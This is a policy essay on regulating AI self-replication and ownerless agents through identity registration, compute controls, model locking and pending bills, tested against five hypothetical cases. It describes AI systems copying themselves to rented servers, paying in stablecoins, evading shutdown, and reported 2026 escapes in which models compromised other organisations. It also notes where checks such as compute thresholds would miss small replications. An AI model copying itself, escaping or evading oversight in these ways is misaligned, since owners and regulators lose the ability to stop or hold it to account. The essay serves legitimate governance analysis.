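5. When an agent wants to buy something, it presents its token. The seller checks the signature against a public key in a national registry and sees whether the purchase is within the agent's limits. Browsers already check the identity of secure websites in much the same way, billions of times a day.

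The law would treat anything signed with the company's key as the company's own act. An A-corp couldn't argue, as an ordinary employer sometimes can, that a subordinate had exceeded its authority. Arbel and colleagues favor this strict rule because courts wouldn't have to decide whether seventeen copies of a model are one agent or seventeen.

Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to prefer registered agents, since a customer with a name and some assets is safer to deal with, but they don't think this would be enough. It wouldn't protect a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, who never chose to deal with it. Some agents would lie about who they were, some sellers want anonymous customers because the goods are illegal, and others would rather not know who their customers are. So Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that take significant economic actions to be registered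 and show their credentials, and require businesses to check them.

A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm the agent caused. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system, and presenting false credentials could lead to civil or criminal penalties. Arbel and colleagues also describe a lighter version limited to high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. It would apply to an agent's bank but not to the company that rented it a server, unless the law counted cloud computing as critical infrastructure.

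The scheme would not forbid copying. The seventeen copies in Arbel and colleagues' example are all lawful, because one A-corp answers for them. The scheme would discourage copying outside the company by making it expensive. An escaped copy would have no A-corp and no money of its own, which Arbel and colleagues call being "effectively unbanked". They compare weights without resources to DNA in a test tube. They also expect sellers of computing power to prefer registered customers, because a contract with an A-corp protects the seller legally.

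That last argument is weak for the sellers that matter most here. A cloud provider that bills at the end of the month needs a customer it can sue, but a seller paid in advance in stablecoins does not. The cost of copying also would not deter an AI whose goal was to have more copies. So the scheme would depend on penalties that sellers feared more than losing a sale.

The proposal would also remove a barrier for AI systems that do have owners. An AI manager with the company's key could lawfully hold money and buy servers, which no AI system can do in its own name today. Arbel and colleagues consider this an advantage because they think an agent with a legal way to pursue its goals has less to gain from going rogue, and that a court can more easily seize assets held in the open.

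### The "pause button"

Identity checks play a smaller part in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that governments could use to stop anyone from training AI models above a chosen size. KYC checks on cloud customers are one of the proposal's four tracing tools. The other three track chip-making equipment, chip production, and finished chips as they change hands.

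Governments or an international regulator would set a threshold of computing power above which a cloud provider would have to verify the customer's identity, obtain documents about the planned AI project and confirm that the customer was following safety rules. The provider would log the customer's use, report suspicious requests and refuse anyone it had not verified. Regulators would audit the records and check names against sanctions lists. Penalties would range from fines to criminal prosecution. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 for KYC failures as evidence that governments can enforce such rules seriously.

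The threshold makes the scheme nearly useless against replication. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention regulatory proposals that set thresholds at 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster. The 64 copies in the earlier example, with one H100 each, could perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, less than a thousandth of the cluster threshold. In a year at full speed they would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the threshold for a training run. To catch one eight-GPU server, a regulator would have to lower the cluster threshold by a factor of 12,500, and the check would then apply to most people who rent GPUs instead of a few large developers.

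Another tool in the same proposal, "model locking", would address copying more directly. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and nobody could run the model elsewhere without a key from an oversight body. An AI that copied its locked weights to a rented server couldn't run them there, whoever had paid for the server. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that the necessary research would take one to five years. Locking would not restrain developers using their own models or affect weights that companies have already published.

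### What legislators have written so far

Self-replication appears in very few laws and bills, and the ones that mention it or come close put their duties on AI developers.

| Measure | Stage in autumn 2026 | Closest it comes to replication | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | A recital names models that make copies of themselves as a risk to consider | Developers of general-purpose models |
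| California's SB 53 | Enacted in 2025 | Models that evade the control of their developer or user | Large developers |
| Sherman amendment | Offered in June | Research into controlling self-replication | Nobody has to |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Power to shut models down | Leading developers |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced in September | Guidelines for finding and tracking agents | Standards agency, then organisations that follow the guidelines |
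| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee | Systems that can subvert shutdown commands | Anyone who develops, deploys, acquires or distributes them |

The EU text, adopted in 2024, is the oldest. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A recital explains a law's purpose but creates no duty by itself.

According to Arbel and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires companies that develop the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk that a model will evade control. A model that copied itself to a rented server against its developer's wishes would presumably count as evading control, but so would a model that evaded control without copying itself. The law firm Steptoe (2026) lists newer state laws on developers in Illinois and New York, along with a Virginia measure on independent organisations that would verify AI systems rather than people.

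The only text in Congress that uses the word "replication" is an amendment that Representative Brad Sherman offered to a House bill. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Sherman (2026) asks the government to research, with AI companies, how to control AI's ability to develop "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" and goals of its own. The amendment is a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion. Office of Rep. Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* describes a separate Sherman bill about the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives.

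The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. The companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to comply, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). These powers would help against a model on its developer's own servers, but the developer has no way to shut down a copy running on a machine that someone else rents out.

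*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It defines the forbidden systems by their abilities, such as matching human performance across many tasks or planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) also lists the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which an AI able to copy itself to other machines might well have. Companies could face forced dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the proposed federal AI department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet. The department would first have to find the machine running the system.

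The bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna plans another, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to a CNBC report relayed by Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Self-improvement is not replication either, since a system can do one without the other. A British bill would also ban superintelligent AI, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

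Only the Stop Rogue AI Act touches on identity. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced it after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It would ask NIST, the US standards agency, for guidelines on how organisations should track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). But an agent's builder is often not the person who runs it. A company that publishes an agent program may have thousands of users it has never met, so verifying the builder would not identify which user started a particular agent.

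Nobody has yet combined a law against AI replication with identity checks. The texts that come closest to addressing replication regulate developers, and the customer identification rules described in earlier sections do not mention it. Any federal bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its current term in early January 2027 will lapse.

### One rule and five cases

Suppose a legislature passed this rule:

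> Nobody may supply computing power, a hosted model or payment services to an AI agent unless a verified human or company has accepted responsibility for the agent and can stop it.

The rule combines the duty to record a responsible person with the ban on serving ownerless agents. The table applies it to five cases.

| Case | Has the agent copied itself? | Does anyone answer for it? | Result under the rule |
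|---|---|---|---|
| A firm runs 10,000 copies on its own cloud account | Yes | The firm | Lawful |
| A verified hobbyist funds an agent and stops watching | Perhaps | The hobbyist, on paper | Lawful while he can still stop it |
| An ownerless agent pays in stablecoins | Perhaps | Nobody | Unlawful to serve |
| An agent uses a stolen account | Perhaps | Nobody; the account holder never agreed | Unlawful to serve, but the supplier may not know |
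| An agent acts behind a shell company | Perhaps | The company, on paper | Lawful if a company's word is enough |

The firm with 10,000 copies has done by far the most copying in the table, but it breaks no rule. Its software may start and stop copies as demand changes, without a human choosing each one, as ordinary web services do. If one copy moved to a server outside the firm's control, that copy would fail the test because the firm could no longer stop it, but the other 9,999 would still pass.

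The hobbyist's case is harder because the rule depends on whether he can stop the agent. He can on the first day, but two years later he may have died or lost the password, and the cloud provider would go on charging his card. A time limit on his authorisation, like the one in Mastercard's draft for shopping agents, would help.

His case also exposes a weakness in the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an owner normally loses only what he put into the company. If the hobbyist put in $500 and his agent did $50,000 of damage, the victim might recover 1% of it. A court could make him pay the rest if it decided the company had too little money for the risks it took. Arbel and colleagues would also accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it, and the case for it already looks strong when somebody starts an agent and walks away.

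The rule would reach the ownerless agent through the seller, since a company that advertises servers with no human account would be easy to prosecute. It would also give courts grounds, which they may now lack, to freeze the agent's stablecoins. But some agents have no single seller. Marino and Juels describe a partnership that lets developers run agents on a blockchain network, inside sealed environments spread over many computers. The owners of those computers may have no way of knowing what they are running, so they may be unable to obey a duty to refuse ownerless agents. The law would have to put the duty on whoever launched the agent or organised the network.

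The stolen account does not meet the rule, but the supplier has a verified name on file and no reason to doubt it. Punishing the supplier would be unfair if it made reasonable checks, and breaking into the account is already a crime. Registration might make matters worse for the victim, because everything a thief signed with an A-corp's stolen master key would count as the company's act. Arbel and colleagues see this as a reason for companies to guard their keys. A lawmaker might prefer the usual rule for payment cards, under which a customer who reports a theft promptly bears little of the loss.

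The shell company passes only because the rule accepts a company's promise. Requiring a named human behind the company, as the A-corp does, would formally close that gap. A paid stand-in could still give his name, as stand-ins do for banks, but he would be accepting responsibility for whatever the agent did, rather than just certifying that he manages a company he has never visited. More people would hesitate to do that if they understood what they were signing.

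### Which copying should be illegal?

The rule allows the AI system that copies itself most but prohibits an ownerless agent that has never copied itself. A ban on replication therefore needs its own definition. The law could make it an offence to cause or recklessly allow an AI system to copy itself onto computers that the person responsible for the system does not control.

The firm would still commit no offence. The hobbyist would commit one if he had reason to expect that his agent would spread to other people's servers. So would a verified owner who deliberately released his agent, although the supplier rule would have let him start because he had given his name.

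The ban would also depend on identity because nobody can tell whether an agent is running on "computers that the person responsible does not control" without knowing who that person is. Suppose a cloud provider finds the same agent running under 64 accounts. If all 64 belong to one software company, this is probably ordinary business. If they belong to 64 strangers, it could be 64 customers using the same popular program, or one agent that has spread. If each account had a responsible person on record, an investigator could ask each of them whether they had started the agent.

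The person who released an ownerless agent may be dead or untraceable, which leaves no one to charge, and then only the supplier's duty has any effect. Neither rule would cover an agent that made hidden copies of itself on its own developer's machines, the possibility that METR studied at four AI companies, because the developer controls those computers, at least legally, and no supplier has sold anything. A law would need to cover that case through duties on developers, as most of the bills do.

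### Objections

Registration could expose people's private lives. The cloud industry's worries about storing passport scans apply here too, but a register of agents would be more revealing because it would record every signed action, and a person's agent may read her email, book her medical appointments and buy her books. Arbel and colleagues reply that a shop would see only the company's credential and that, as with a credit card, the link to a human would stay hidden unless investigators required its disclosure.

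That reply is hard to reconcile with their demand that A-corps disclose their owners. If anyone can look up who owns a company, the shop can too. A registry could publish the keys and keep the owners' names sealed, but a victim would then need a court order or an official's help to find out whom to sue. I guess most legislatures would accept that drawback, since car registration works roughly this way in many places.

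Identity checks could exclude people who have no official proof of identity, a group the World Bank has estimated at roughly 800 million. Arbel and colleagues point out that their scheme adds no checks for people who buy things for themselves, but that will help less if agents become the usual way to shop or deal with a government office. A spending threshold of $500 would protect most people without proof of identity, because somebody whose agent costs $20 a month would fall well below it. A charity or a library could also accept responsibility for the agents of people who can't register their own. But the threshold would also let small ownerless agents through, and the model's host would have to stop most of them.

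The business might move to countries that don't enforce the rules. Marino and Juels note that cryptocurrency users already choose exchanges and stablecoins that have poor checks or are based where there is little regulation. Arbel and colleagues hope that if the largest economies acted first, others would follow to keep access to their markets, and that countries would recognise each other's registers as they recognise each other's companies. Al Ramiah and colleagues would rely on controlling chips. A government could deny firmware updates or manufacturing tools to those who broke the rules, and rich countries could help pay for inspections in poorer ones.

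Control over chips gives the US an advantage, as the November export rule shows, but the rule's threshold is too high for this purpose. To cover a single eight-GPU H100 server, the US would have to lower it from 12 million TPP to about 127,000 and demand checks on almost everyone who rents American AI chips abroad. Foreign governments would resist, and the data centres might buy their chips elsewhere. A country with lax rules but few chips could host only a limited number of AI systems, so moving abroad would probably help a small population of them more than a large one.

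I think the most serious objection is that registration would create false confidence. The systems in the best-known escapes of 2026 all had large, rich and easily identified owners. MeriTalk describes OpenAI's models breaking out of a test environment and compromising Hugging Face, Claude models entering the systems of three organisations, and a Meta model hacking another company after a configuration mistake. All of these systems would have passed the five-case rule's identity test just before the incidents.

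Arbel and colleagues would have the law act on the A-corp as well as its owner, by taking the company's money when it does harm, so that the AI systems running it have a reason to behave. Whether AI systems would respond to fines is untested. A more modest reply is that a register need only work like number plates, which don't make drivers careful but do let the police find a car's owner after a crash, and make a car without one stand out.

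That reply holds only if the owner, once found, can stop the agent. The rule above requires that the responsible person "can stop" it, but a name in a database doesn't show that they can. The AI Kill Switch Act would require leading developers to build and maintain the means to stop their models. A law on ownerless agents could similarly require anyone who accepts responsibility for an agent to have a way to stop it, with a test before the first server starts and at each renewal of the registration.
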